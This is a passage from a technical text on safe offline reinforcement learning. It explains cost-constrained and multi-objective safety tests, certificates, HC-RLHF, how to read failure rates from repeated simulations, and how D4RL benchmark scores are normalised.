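So far, "safe" has meant that a policy's return is not much below a baseline or a threshold. In the literature, it can also mean that the policy keeps a cost, or the probability of a bad event, under a limit. Suppose some patients find the clinic's texts annoying and block its number, and the clinic wants C(π), the share of patients who do this under policy π, to be at most 5%. A safety test computes an upper confidence bound on C(π) from held-out data and accepts the policy if the bound is at most 5%.

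| Policy | Attendance | Blocked numbers | Within the limit | Beats the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One text to everyone (baseline) | 50% | 4% | Yes | – |
| No texts | 40% | 0% | Yes | No |
| A text every day | 58% | 9% | No | Yes |
| Two texts to new patients, none to regulars | 56% | 2.5% | Yes | Yes |

The policy of sending no texts passes the test easily but lowers the clinic's attendance by ten points. Daily texts raise attendance but fail the test, given enough data. An algorithm that takes the easy option of always keeping the baseline does no damage, but the easiest way to meet a cost limit is to text nobody, which is worse than the baseline.

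Keeping the baseline after a failed test isn't always safe in this second sense either. If the limit were 3%, the clinic's baseline would already exceed it.

### Constraints that the user writes

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework that covers both meanings. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it tries to maximise some objective while satisfying

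Pr[ gᵢ(π̂) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δᵢ

for every constraint i. The user chooses each gᵢ, which is positive when a policy behaves in an undesirable way, and each failure probability δᵢ. With g(π) = J(π₀) − J(π), the constraint is a guarantee against any loss of return. With g(π) = C(π) − 0.05, it is the clinic's limit on blocked numbers. Thomas and colleagues describe HCPI and SPIBB as algorithms of this kind that accept only one definition of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the return.

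The user has to recognise harm but doesn't need to know which policies cause it. UMass Amherst's web page *AI Safety* gives the example of a medical researcher who looks at past blood-sugar traces and marks those with dangerously low values. The algorithm can then use importance weighting to estimate how often such traces would occur under a new policy.

Thomas and colleagues tried this in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The policy sets two parameters of a calculator that recommends an insulin dose before each meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal, and too little leaves blood sugar high. The constraint, with δ = 0.05, was that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, must be no more prevalent than under the initial policy.

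There were only 27 candidates, so the algorithm tested all of them on the whole dataset and chose the one with the highest estimated return among those that passed. It compared a lower bound for each candidate with an upper bound for the initial policy. The Bonferroni correction for these 28 bounds raises the normal quantile from 1.645 to about 2.91.

In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it found new policies with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm that chose the policy with the highest estimated return often made low blood sugar more common, even though the return penalised it. Both algorithms often increased the time with high blood sugar, which the constraint didn't limit.

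They then ran 32 trials with a constraint on high blood sugar instead. All 27 candidates either broke this constraint or lowered the expected return, and the algorithm output "no solution found" each time. Thomas and colleagues call this ideal behaviour, but the constraint alone doesn't ensure it. Their published pseudocode tests the return only if the user adds that test, so a candidate that reduced high blood sugar but lowered the return would have been a valid answer.

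### No loss on any of several rewards

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, bring the comparison with the baseline back in. Their setting has d different rewards, one of which can be a cost with its sign reversed, and they want a policy that loses at most ζ on each of them:

Pr[ Jₖ(π̂) > Jₖ(π₀) − ζ for every k | D ] > 1 − δ.

The user also supplies a weight for each reward, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum of returns on the estimated model. Soft-SPIBB's budget ε limits how far the new policy can depart from the baseline where records are few. The new policy must also perform at least as well as the baseline on the estimated model, in every state and for each reward separately. Without this second restriction, a large gain in one reward could outweigh a loss in another.

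Satija and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grids of 10 × 10 cells, with pits in about 30% of the cells. The first reward was 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The second was −1 for each action taken in a pit. They ran each grid with 12 settings of weights and baseline quality, and with datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either reward.

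Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often at every dataset size. Adding the reward-by-reward restriction but not the budget still failed often when data were scarce. Multi-Objective SPIBB and a version of HCPI with one lower bound per reward both kept the failure rate below the chosen δ of 10%. With tuned settings, Multi-Objective SPIBB gained more than HCPI from the same data.

The theorem doesn't explain this low failure rate, because its slack is εVmax/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.1, a largest return of 1,000 and γ = 0.99, that is 10,000, ten times the largest return. The HCPI version has a different weakness. As Satija and colleagues write it, the search is restricted to policies that pass on the test set, so the multiple-comparisons problem returns if the search checks many policies.

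Their second experiment uses hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 actions. The first reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. The second is −10 for each treatment that clinicians gave fewer than ten times in the patient's current state.

Nobody treated a patient with these policies. Satija and colleagues judged them by two off-policy estimates, doubly robust and weighted doubly robust, averaged over ten random splits of the records. A policy "violates" a constraint in their results if its average estimate is worse than the clinicians', so the verdict involves no confidence bound. The doubly robust estimates for policies trained with all the weight on survival were:

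| Policy | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Reward-by-reward restriction, no budget | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.11 | 13.42 |

The policy in the second row seems to earn far more than the baseline but fails the other requirement. Its estimate of 97.68 out of a possible 100 would mean that about 99% of patients survived, so the estimate is probably wrong. The policy in the third row breaks the constraint on rare treatments according to this estimator but meets it according to the other, which gives 13.56. Multi-Objective SPIBB's estimated gain in survival is 1.33, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.87 across splits.

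With equal weights on the two rewards, every method did well on both, and Multi-Objective SPIBB had the same estimates as the method without the budget.

Another measure is how often a policy recommends vasopressors in the 722 states where clinicians usually give none. A policy trained only on survival did so in 562 of these states, and Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights did so in 93. The second policy stays closer to common practice, which its second reward was meant to encourage, but this count isn't evidence about survival.

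### Certificates for actions and for training data

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 certify something narrower than the expected cost of the returned policy. Galesloot and colleagues add a *shield* to SPIBB, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the algorithm optimises the policy. The user must know which states are unsafe, which states are targets, and which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are. The method then works as follows:

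1. From the data, it computes an interval for every transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action, it finds the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in the intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. It allows the action only if this probability is above 1 − θ.

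The certificate therefore concerns what is still possible after each action. It doesn't limit the policy's total risk to θ, because the calculation ignores risks already taken. Suppose θ = 0.2, and a risky action leads to an unsafe state 10% of the time but otherwise leaves a safe route to the target. The shield allows this action. A policy that takes such an action ten times in a row reaches an unsafe state with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but still counts as "θ-safe" by the paper's definition.

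The certificate also requires at least one passing action in every state. If a state has none, the method allows the actions closest to the threshold, without a guarantee. This can easily happen with little data. In an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and three possible next cells for each, estimating every transition probability to within 0.1 at δ = 0.1 takes about 480 visits per state-action pair.

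SPIBB's guarantee still holds, but relative to the shielded baseline, which is the original baseline with its forbidden actions removed and their probability spread evenly over the rest. The shielded baseline could have a lower return than the original, so a policy that loses little against it may lose more against the original, which is the policy in use.

Galesloot and colleagues measured returns in 1,000 runs on each of four simulated problems. Shielding helped most when data were scarce, and in a Pacman maze the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. Part of this advantage must come from the extra knowledge, since only the shielded methods start with information about which states are unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues also judged safety from the returns, because a negative return implies some chance of entering an unsafe state, but that chance can exist even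 when the return is positive.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the training data and state that the certificate doesn't cover the policy. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one, and a network learns from these choices to score whole trajectories. The method keeps the trajectories that score above a cut-off and trains a policy to imitate them. To choose the cut-off, it draws 200 trajectories at random and checks whether each exceeded its cost budget. Over this draw, the method has a probability of at most δ of certifying a selection in which more than a fraction α of the trajectories are unsafe.

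The experiments use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The strictest cut-off keeps the top 15% of trajectories, which includes about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. The method issues a certificate only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. The guarantee requires correct labels, randomly drawn labelled trajectories, and scores fixed beforehand. Poor scores make certificates rarer but don't invalidate the guarantee.

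Haroon and Fleming report policies within the cost limit on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but only four tasks had a certificate. The table compares imitating all the data with imitating the selection on four of the tasks:

| Task (cost limit) | All data: reward, cost | Selection: reward, cost | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 (25) | 17.46, 36.9 | 7.19, 8.7 | Yes |
| PointButton1 (25) | 7.45, 50.9 | −0.10, 14.3 | No |
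| CarButton1 (25) | −3.11, 43.4 | 0.99, 14.6 | No |
| Swimmer (20) | 120, 92 | 116, 59 | No |

On the first two tasks, the policy met the limit but lost more than half of the reward. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within α, but the policy's cost was almost three times the limit. Even a policy trained only on Swimmer trajectories within the budget had an average cost of 37. Imitation makes mistakes, and the certificate doesn't account for how far a trajectory exceeds its budget.

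As with other safety tests, δ doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On the Ant task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

Haroon and Fleming also bounded the expected cost of the finished policies directly, and on 10 of the 15 tasks the bound was within the limit for every training seed. But this bound uses episodes collected by running the policy, so it isn't available offline.

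### Harm to one person, and harm as a model scores it

Jin and Egami's Conformal Policy Learning keeps the individual harm rate they define at or below a limit α. It applies to a single yes-or-no decision with a yes-or-no outcome, for a person from the same population as the data. In a randomised experiment, the limit holds at any sample size, even if the outcome model is poor. With observational data, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if there is no hidden confounding and the analyst can consistently estimate either the treatment probabilities or the outcomes.

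Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. A text did not harm patients who got one and came to the appointment, and it would not have harmed patients who got none and stayed away, but it might harm any other patient. If 60% of patients attend with a text and 40% without, the share that texts harm could be anything from 0 to 40%. To guard against the worst case, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm each new person, and treats that person only if the p-value is at most α.

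The limit applies to the probability that a patient is both treated and harmed, so it can be weak for those who are treated. If α = 5% and the policy treats 10% of patients, up to half of those treated could be worse off.

The certificate does imply a weak comparison of returns. Each harmed patient reduces the number of attendances by one, and no other patient reduces it, so attendance is at most α below what it would be without texts. This bound holds only on average over possible datasets, and only against the baseline of treating nobody. The evidence that the policy improves the average outcome comes from simulations and a theorem about large samples.

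*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* certifies that a language model's average cost, as scored by a learned cost model, is within a limit. People mark the more harmful answer in each pair, and the cost model learns to predict these choices. A separate model learns helpfulness in the same way. The method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model to be helpful under a pessimistic version of the cost limit. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, and HC-RLHF returns it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Because the language model can write new answers to these prompts, the test doesn't need importance weights.

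The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the held-out ones and that the average cost is normally distributed. It doesn't cover errors in the cost model. The main experiments set the limit on average cost at zero, but an average below zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. The cost model's training depends only on the difference between the costs of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the human choices equally well. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, used extra training terms to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves them out.

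In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. But every candidate passed its test, so the trials don't show whether the test would stop a bad one. HC-RLHF doesn't guarantee helpfulness, but on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times.

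### Passing both tests

The clinic needs two tests to claim that a policy keeps blocked numbers under 5% and doesn't reduce attendance. The usual approach is Bonferroni's correction, which splits δ between the tests, so each gets 0.025 when δ = 0.05. Satija and colleagues use it in their version of HCPI.

The clinic needs the split to publish both bounds as numbers, such as "at most 4% blocked and a gain of at least 2 points", but not to decide whether to adopt one candidate that the training data have already fixed. A candidate that breaks the cost limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the cost test, and requiring it to pass a second test can't make its adoption more likely. The same reasoning applies to a candidate that is worse than the baseline. The clinic can therefore run both tests at the full 5% and still have at most a 5% chance of adopting a policy that breaks either requirement.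 With several candidates, it would still have to correct for their number.

Requiring a policy to pass two tests reduces power even without a split. For example, the last policy in the clinic's table has 56% attendance, against a known 50%, and 2.5% blocked numbers. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for the weighted returns, as before, and 0.25 for the weighted costs, and that the two test results are independent.

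| Requirement | Chance of passing with 400 test episodes | Test episodes for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attendance only, at 5% | 44% | 1,100 |
| Both tests, at 5% each | 28% | 1,200 |
| Both tests, at 2.5% each | 17% | 1,500 |

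## Counting successes and failures in repeated simulations

A clinic that adopts a policy after a safety test may never find out whether the test was right. In a simulator, researchers know the true environment, so they can compute any policy's expected return and check. Laroche and colleagues ran what has become the standard experiment 100,000 times:

1. Run the behaviour policy in the simulator to produce a fresh dataset.
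2. Give the dataset to each algorithm, which returns one policy.
3. Compute the true expected return of each returned policy.
4. Record the results, throw the dataset away and start again.

The algorithms see only the dataset. For one group of problems, each run also began by generating a new random environment.

### Four summaries of the same runs

Besides the harm rate and the improvement rate, there are two common ways to summarise the runs. The mean is the average true return of all the returned policies. The *1%-CVaR* (conditional value at risk) is the average over the worst 1% of runs. Suppose the clinic's baseline has an attendance of 60%, and three methods each run on 1,000 simulated datasets:

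| Method | Attendance under the returned policies | Mean | Worst 1% | Harm rate | Improvement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 66% in 990 runs, 30% in 10 | 65.6% | 30% | 1% | 99% |
| B | 62% in 700 runs, 60% (the baseline) in 300 | 61.4% | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| C | 66% in 600 runs, 59.5% in 400 | 63.4% | 59.5% | 40% | 60% |

Method A has the best mean and the best improvement rate, but on one dataset in a hundred it halves the clinic's attendance. Method C has by far the highest harm rate, although it never loses more than half a point.

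The main SPIBB papers report the mean and the average of the worst 1% of runs, but a reader can sometimes work out an upper limit on the harm rate from the second figure. If the worst 1% of runs average above the baseline, the harm rate must be below 1%, because otherwise all of those runs would be below the baseline and so would their average. A harm rate below 1% doesn't guarantee that this average is above the baseline, since a single terrible run can pull it down.

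Wienhöft and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times, so their worst 1% contains only ten runs, compared with 1,000 for Laroche and colleagues. One more disastrous run among those ten can change their average a lot.

### Good averages with disastrous runs

Laroche and colleagues' first problem is a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy has 0.6.

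Ordinary learning on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs performed far worse than the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them, which makes the estimated model unreliable for those actions.

RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty of κ/√(number of visits) from each reward, had one of the two best means, but some of its runs on small datasets were disastrous. It also worked well only at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. Laroche and colleagues could find the right κ because they had the simulator, but a clinic with only logged data could not.

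SPIBB was safe by the worst-1% measure, except for slight losses at low thresholds with datasets of ten episodes. The looser variant, which has no safety theorem, did better than the version that has one.

HCPI was also nearly safe, but its guarantee can't explain this. Laroche and colleagues tuned the allowed failure probability δ for performance and chose 0.9, which permits a bad policy on up to 90% of datasets.

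Laroche and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on how good the baseline was. In the randomly generated environments, they set the baseline's performance on a scale from 0 (a policy that acts at random) to 1 (the best policy). With a baseline at 0.1, ordinary learning and RaMDP had the best mean performance and were safe, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a baseline at 0.9, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

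They add that a normalised score of −0.5 is still good and that their theorem predicts such a loss. On the normalised scale, the baseline scores 0 and the best policy 1, so with this baseline −0.5 corresponds to 0.85 on the original scale, which is a small loss. But the theorem doesn't usefully predict it. With 50 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and their threshold of N∧ = 10, the theorem's allowance for error is about 236 in a problem where returns lie between 0 and 1, so any loss would be compatible with it.

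Laroche and colleagues also tested the neural-network version of SPIBB in 300 runs on a simulated helicopter. Ordinary deep Q-learning had a much lower average return than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved the average return at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the return in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

Here they had to estimate each policy's return from a limited number of flights, so even the baseline, which is the same policy in every run, has a "worst 10%" below its own mean. This noise would make a simple count of harmful runs unreliable. A method that always output the baseline would appear to do harm in half of the runs if its estimated return fell above and below the true value equally often.

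### Settings tuned for performance

Scholl and colleagues compared a larger group of methods in 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks, the random environments (with a baseline at 0.9) and the Wet Chicken river. They first searched for the settings that gave each method the best performance. In a later experiment on Wet Chicken, they looked for settings that would make the safety bounds useful. The two sets of values are very far apart:

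| Method and setting | Tuned, random environments | Tuned, Wet Chicken | For a useful bound, Wet Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIBB, threshold N∧ | 10 | 7 | About 2 million |
| Adv-Soft-SPIBB, budget ε | 2 | 1 | At most 0.01 |
| Adv-Soft-SPIBB, failure probability δ | 1 | 1 | Close to 0 |
| DUIPI, penalty ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.33 |

With the tuned settings, the other guarantees are as empty as SPIBB's. For Adv-Soft-SPIBB, δ = 1 means the bound holds with probability at least zero. Even if it always held, a budget of ε = 1 permits a loss of 800 on Wet Chicken, where returns lie between 0 and 80. DUIPI subtracts ξ standard deviations from each action's estimated value. If its assumptions are right, the resulting bound holds with 99% confidence at ξ = 2.33, but with only 69% at ξ = 0.5 and 54% at ξ = 0.1.

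The experiments with tuned settings compare rules of thumb, though some of these methods have provable guarantees at other settings. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, usually had the best mean performance. Methods that limit how far the policy may move from the baseline usually did best in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which has no safety proof, was the best method in the SPIBB family on both benchmarks and by both measures. The approximate form of Soft-SPIBB, whose proof Scholl and colleagues had just refuted, came second in the worst-1% comparison, slightly ahead of their repaired version. The original SPIBB and its looser variant came last.

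### Why the unproved methods had better worst cases

A proof has to cover every environment that meets its assumptions, including ones designed to make an algorithm fail, like the counterexample to Soft-SPIBB. The worst 1% of runs on Wet Chicken cover only the unluckiest datasets from a single environment. A restriction that the proof needs for some other environment may therefore only limit the policy's improvement on Wet Chicken.

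SPIBB can't lower the probability of a rarely recorded action, even one that looks bad. Its looser variant can, and so can Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which doesn't count the reduction against its budget. Lowering the probability of such an action is usually a good choice, because a reasonable baseline takes its worse actions less often.

Laroche and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they collected the data with a policy that acts at random. Because an action's rarity no longer indicated that the baseline avoided it, the looser variant lost its advantage, and the version with the proof did slightly better.

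The baseline on Wet Chicken is also far from the best policy, so an algorithm that changes too little misses much of the possible return. Scholl and colleagues halved the budget of Adv-Soft-SPIBB from 0.01 to 0.005, which lowered the permitted loss from 8 to 4. With a million recorded steps, the average return of the worst 1% of runs fell from 32.1 to 30.9, because the stricter guarantee kept the policy closer to the baseline.

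### Comparing the bounds with what happened

For their experiment with useful bounds, Scholl and colleagues used a slightly more random baseline with an expected return of 29.5. They left out SPIBB because with a threshold of about two million it would have returned the baseline unless the dataset had far more than ten million steps. They ran Adv-Soft-SPIBB with both Hoeffding's inequality and a tighter one, and the algorithm's guaranteed level was 21.5 regardless of the amount of data.

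| Recorded steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding: worst 1% | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, tighter inequality: worst 1% | DUIPI: worst 1% | DUIPI: bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

All the worst-1% averages are above 29.5, so each method's harm rate was below 1% at every size. The guarantee for Adv-Soft-SPIBB is much weaker, because it only rules out losses of more than 8. At a million steps, the certified 21.5 is 10.6 points below the worst-1% average with Hoeffding's inequality and 13.9 points below it with the tighter inequality, which lets the algorithm change the policy more for the same permitted loss.

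At a million steps, DUIPI's bound is 8.1 above the baseline and only 0.4 below DUIPI's measured worst 1%. If the bound is valid, it certifies a large improvement, which Adv-Soft-SPIBB can't do at any sample size. With up to 50,000 steps, though, DUIPI only removed the baseline's random actions.

DUIPI's bound assumes a normal distribution, ignores correlations, and relies on a linear approximation of how errors in the estimated transition probabilities and rewards affect the estimated values. Scholl and colleagues also had to add a rule against choosing actions that never occur in the data, because the original method sometimes chose them.

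All the settings were chosen so that each bound should hold in at least 99% of runs, and no run broke any of them. For DUIPI, this is good evidence that the approximations were harmless on this river with this baseline, but it doesn't prove that they are harmless on other problems. Scholl and colleagues thought that DUIPI had serious trouble estimating the variance on the same river in the experiment with tuned settings.

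### How often High Confidence Policy Improvement was wrong

Thomas and colleagues measured error rates by running Daedalus2, the round-by-round version of HCPI, on three problems with δ = 0.05 and counting how often it accepted a policy whose true return was below the threshold b.

| Problem | Trials | Simulated episodes used to score a policy | Measured error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld, 4 × 4 cells | 100 | 100,000 | 0 |
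| Mountain Car | 100 | 10,000 | Below 0.6% |
| Digital marketing | 10 | 20,000 | 0 |

The digital marketing problem, choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, uses real data from a Fortune 20 company, but Thomas and colleagues scored the new policies on simulated episodes. The zero in the last row therefore depends on how well the simulation represents the company's customers.

The Mountain Car error rate of just under 0.6% is probably per test rather than per trial, since one error in 100 trials would already be 1%. With 50 new episodes per round and up to 900 episodes, each trial has 18 rounds, so 100 trials have 1,800 tests, and about ten of them would be errors. If each error occurred in a different trial, one trial in ten would have accepted a bad policy at some point. This would still be consistent with δ = 0.05, which applies to each round separately.

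Only candidates just below b have close to a 5% chance of passing by mistake, so an error rate well below 5% doesn't show that the test is stricter than it needs to be. Measuring how cautious the lower bounds are requires comparing them with a known mean.

Thomas and colleagues counted errors across repeated simulations in the test on artificial data described in the opening section. The data had a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, so a 95% lower bound was an error if it was above 100. The concentration inequality produced no errors, while the t-test and the bootstrap both had error rates close to the permitted 5% on large samples.

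By my calculation, with 2,000 samples the t bound would average about 97, and the concentration inequality with a well-chosen cap would give about 94. The inequality's margin is more than twice as large, so a candidate needs a correspondingly larger gain to pass.

### Reporting a frequency without a guarantee

Repeated simulations can estimate a method's success rate even when no usable theorem covers the method. Suppose the method returns a policy better than the baseline in 47 of 50 simulated runs, each with a fresh dataset. The observed rate is 94%, and the exact 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 83% to 99%. If the underlying rate were at the lower end, only 2.5% of such 50-run experiments would have 47 or more successes. If it were at the upper end, only 2.5% would have 47 or fewer. These runs therefore don't show that the method succeeds at least 95% of the time, or even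 90%.

A result with no failures also needs an upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Runs, all without failure | Failure rates still possible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Up to about 26% |
| 100 | Up to about 3% |
| 10,000 | Up to about 0.03% |

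If each trial counts once, the ten digital marketing trials are compatible with a failure rate of 25%, five times the permitted 5%. The 100 gridworld trials put the rate below 5%. The 10,000 Wet Chicken runs by Scholl and colleagues put each bound's failure rate below 0.03%, when the settings allowed 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs with no failures, or 153 runs with three.

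These calculations require independent runs. If the 50 runs came from five datasets with ten training seeds each, there would be only five independent datasets, and even with no failures on any of them, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

Pooling different settings can also mislead. Sawarni and colleagues summarise their error rates across more than 2,000 repetitions. In principle, 20 settings with 100 repetitions each could have a pooled harm rate of 2% with all 40 failures in one setting. A reader who cares about one setting needs that setting's failure count, though 100 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate. Five failures in 100 runs, for example, give an interval of about 1.6% to 11%.

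### What more runs can't fix

More simulation runs narrow the interval, but it still describes only the environment, baseline, dataset size and settings that were simulated. In Laroche and colleagues' 5 × 5 grid, ordinary learning was sometimes unsafe even on very large datasets collected by the baseline. When a random policy collected the data, ordinary learning became safe at 100 episodes. Both results come from 100,000 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

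*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) compared SPIBB using the true behaviour policy with SPIBB using probabilities estimated from the data, on a 10 × 10 grid. The average of the worst 5% of runs was clearly lower with the estimates. Simão and colleagues had found only a slight loss from estimating the baseline in small finite problems. One possible reason for the difference is that small datasets give poor estimates in rarely visited states, where SPIBB copies the baseline. If a state occurs twice in the data, an action's estimated probability there can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

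Sharma and colleagues' method changes the policy only where an action has at least N∧ records and looks no worse than the behaviour policy, and it follows the behaviour policy in all other states. Raising N∧ improved the worst runs but lowered the mean. The method did well in their simulations, but they designed two of the environments to show how earlier methods fail. That is a reasonable way to demonstrate a weakness, but success rates in such environments give little evidence of how often a user would meet the same problem.

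The success rate depends on the algorithm's settings as much as on the environment. In the Soft-SPIBB experiments, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of N∧ = 10 for SPIBB because that value "seems to offer the best compromise". If a researcher picks a threshold after seeing the true returns, the success rate is what a user would get if they already knew the best threshold. A fairer experiment would fix the threshold beforehand, or have the algorithm choose it from each dataset, and count that choice as part of the method.

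A report of the 47 successes should therefore include the conditions and the size of the losses:

Each of the 50 runs of the simulated clinic used a fresh dataset of 1,000 patients, with N∧ = 10 fixed in advance. The returned policy had higher expected attendance than the baseline in 47 runs (94%; 95% interval 83% to 99%). In the other three runs, expected attendance was lower by at most 2 points.

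This version claims too much:

> Our method safely improves on current practice with 94% confidence.

The 94% is an observed share of simulated runs, but the word "confidence" makes it sound like a guarantee with δ = 0.06. "Safely" leaves out the three runs that did harm. "Current practice" suggests a real clinic, but the method has only beaten a baseline in a simulator.

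## Benchmark scores in deep offline reinforcement learning

The simulations in the last section drew a new dataset for every run. Researchers working on deep offline methods usually all train on the same published datasets and compare scores. These scores are the main evidence that methods such as CQL work, because the methods' improvement theorems don't give usable numbers.

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published the most widely used collection of such datasets, each with a simulator. One of the simulators is Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. To get a score, a researcher does the following:

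1. Train a policy on the dataset, which typically holds about a million recorded steps.
2. Run the policy in the simulator for a number of episodes and average the total undiscounted reward.
3. Rescale the average, and repeat the process with a few training seeds.

The rescaling is

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return),

so a policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For Hopper, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists a random return of −20.27 and an expert return of 3,234.3. A policy that earns 1,932 per episode therefore scores 60.

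The "expert" score, which is set to 100, depends on the task. For Hopper, it is the score of a policy that another algorithm trained online. For a ball in a maze, it is the score of the hand-designed controller that also collected the data. For a four-legged robot in a maze, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Of these three tasks, 100 represents the behaviour policy's score only in the ball maze.

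### What a score of 60 leaves out

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that all the datasets for one simulator share the same two reference returns. But the policies that produced the datasets range from random to expert. *Medium* data come from a half-trained policy, *medium-replay* data are everything recorded while training a policy up to that level, and *medium-expert* data are an equal mixture of medium and expert data.

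The table compares the average score in each Hopper dataset, taken from *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (2022), with the scores of three learned policies, taken from *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025). The two papers probably used the same release of the data. The clone is a network that learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values using only actions that occur in the data.

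| Hopper dataset | Average in the data | Clone | IQL | CQL | IQL, if the data's average is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.2 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 6.1 |
| Medium-replay | 15.0 | 25.0 | 73.5 | 103.0 | 4.9 |
| Medium | 44.3 | 55.7 | 64.7 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 108.4 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| Expert | 108.2 | 109.5 | 105.5 | 1.4 | 0.97 |

A score of 60 would be four times the average of the medium-replay data, but little more than half the average of the expert data. IQL's high score of 105.5 on the expert data is the only one of its five scores below the data's average, and the gap is smaller than the spread across seeds. IQL scored only 7.3 on the random data, but that is six times the data's average.

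The last column uses a different scale:

relative score = (return − random return) / (average return in the dataset − random return).

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) scores all its policies this way. A relative score above 1 means the policy earned more than the average recorded episode. Omi and colleagues call this average "expert" performance even when a half-trained policy produced the data, so a reader used to D4RL could easily misread their numbers.

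The relative scale fails when the data are no better than random. In D4RL's random dataset for HalfCheetah, a running robot, the average score is −0.07. IQL scores 12.5 there, which is an improvement, but its relative score would be about −180.

### Data, clone or rival

"Our method improves performance" can mean that the new policy beats the behaviour policy, that it beats a policy cloned from the data, or that the new algorithm beats another algorithm. In the Hopper results, some of these claims hold while others fail. On the medium-replay data, IQL beats the data and the clone but loses to CQL. On the expert data, IQL is slightly worse than both the data and the clone, but a paper that compared it only with CQL could report a lead of 104 points.

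A guarantee proved for an idealised algorithm may not hold for the trained network. Kumar and colleagues proved a "ζ-safe" improvement for an idealised version of CQL, but in the same table the trained network scores 1.4 on a dataset with an average score of 108.2.

Beating the data's average return is often easy. In the full results from Jackson and colleagues, behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, does so on 13 of 15 datasets for walking and running robots. One likely reason is that a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so better episodes tend to last longer and supply more of the training data. If half of the episodes last 100 steps and the other half last 900, the better half supplies 90% of the steps, but the average return counts every episode equally. Another likely reason is that the behaviour policy often adds deliberate randomness to its actions, which the cloned policy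 can leave out.

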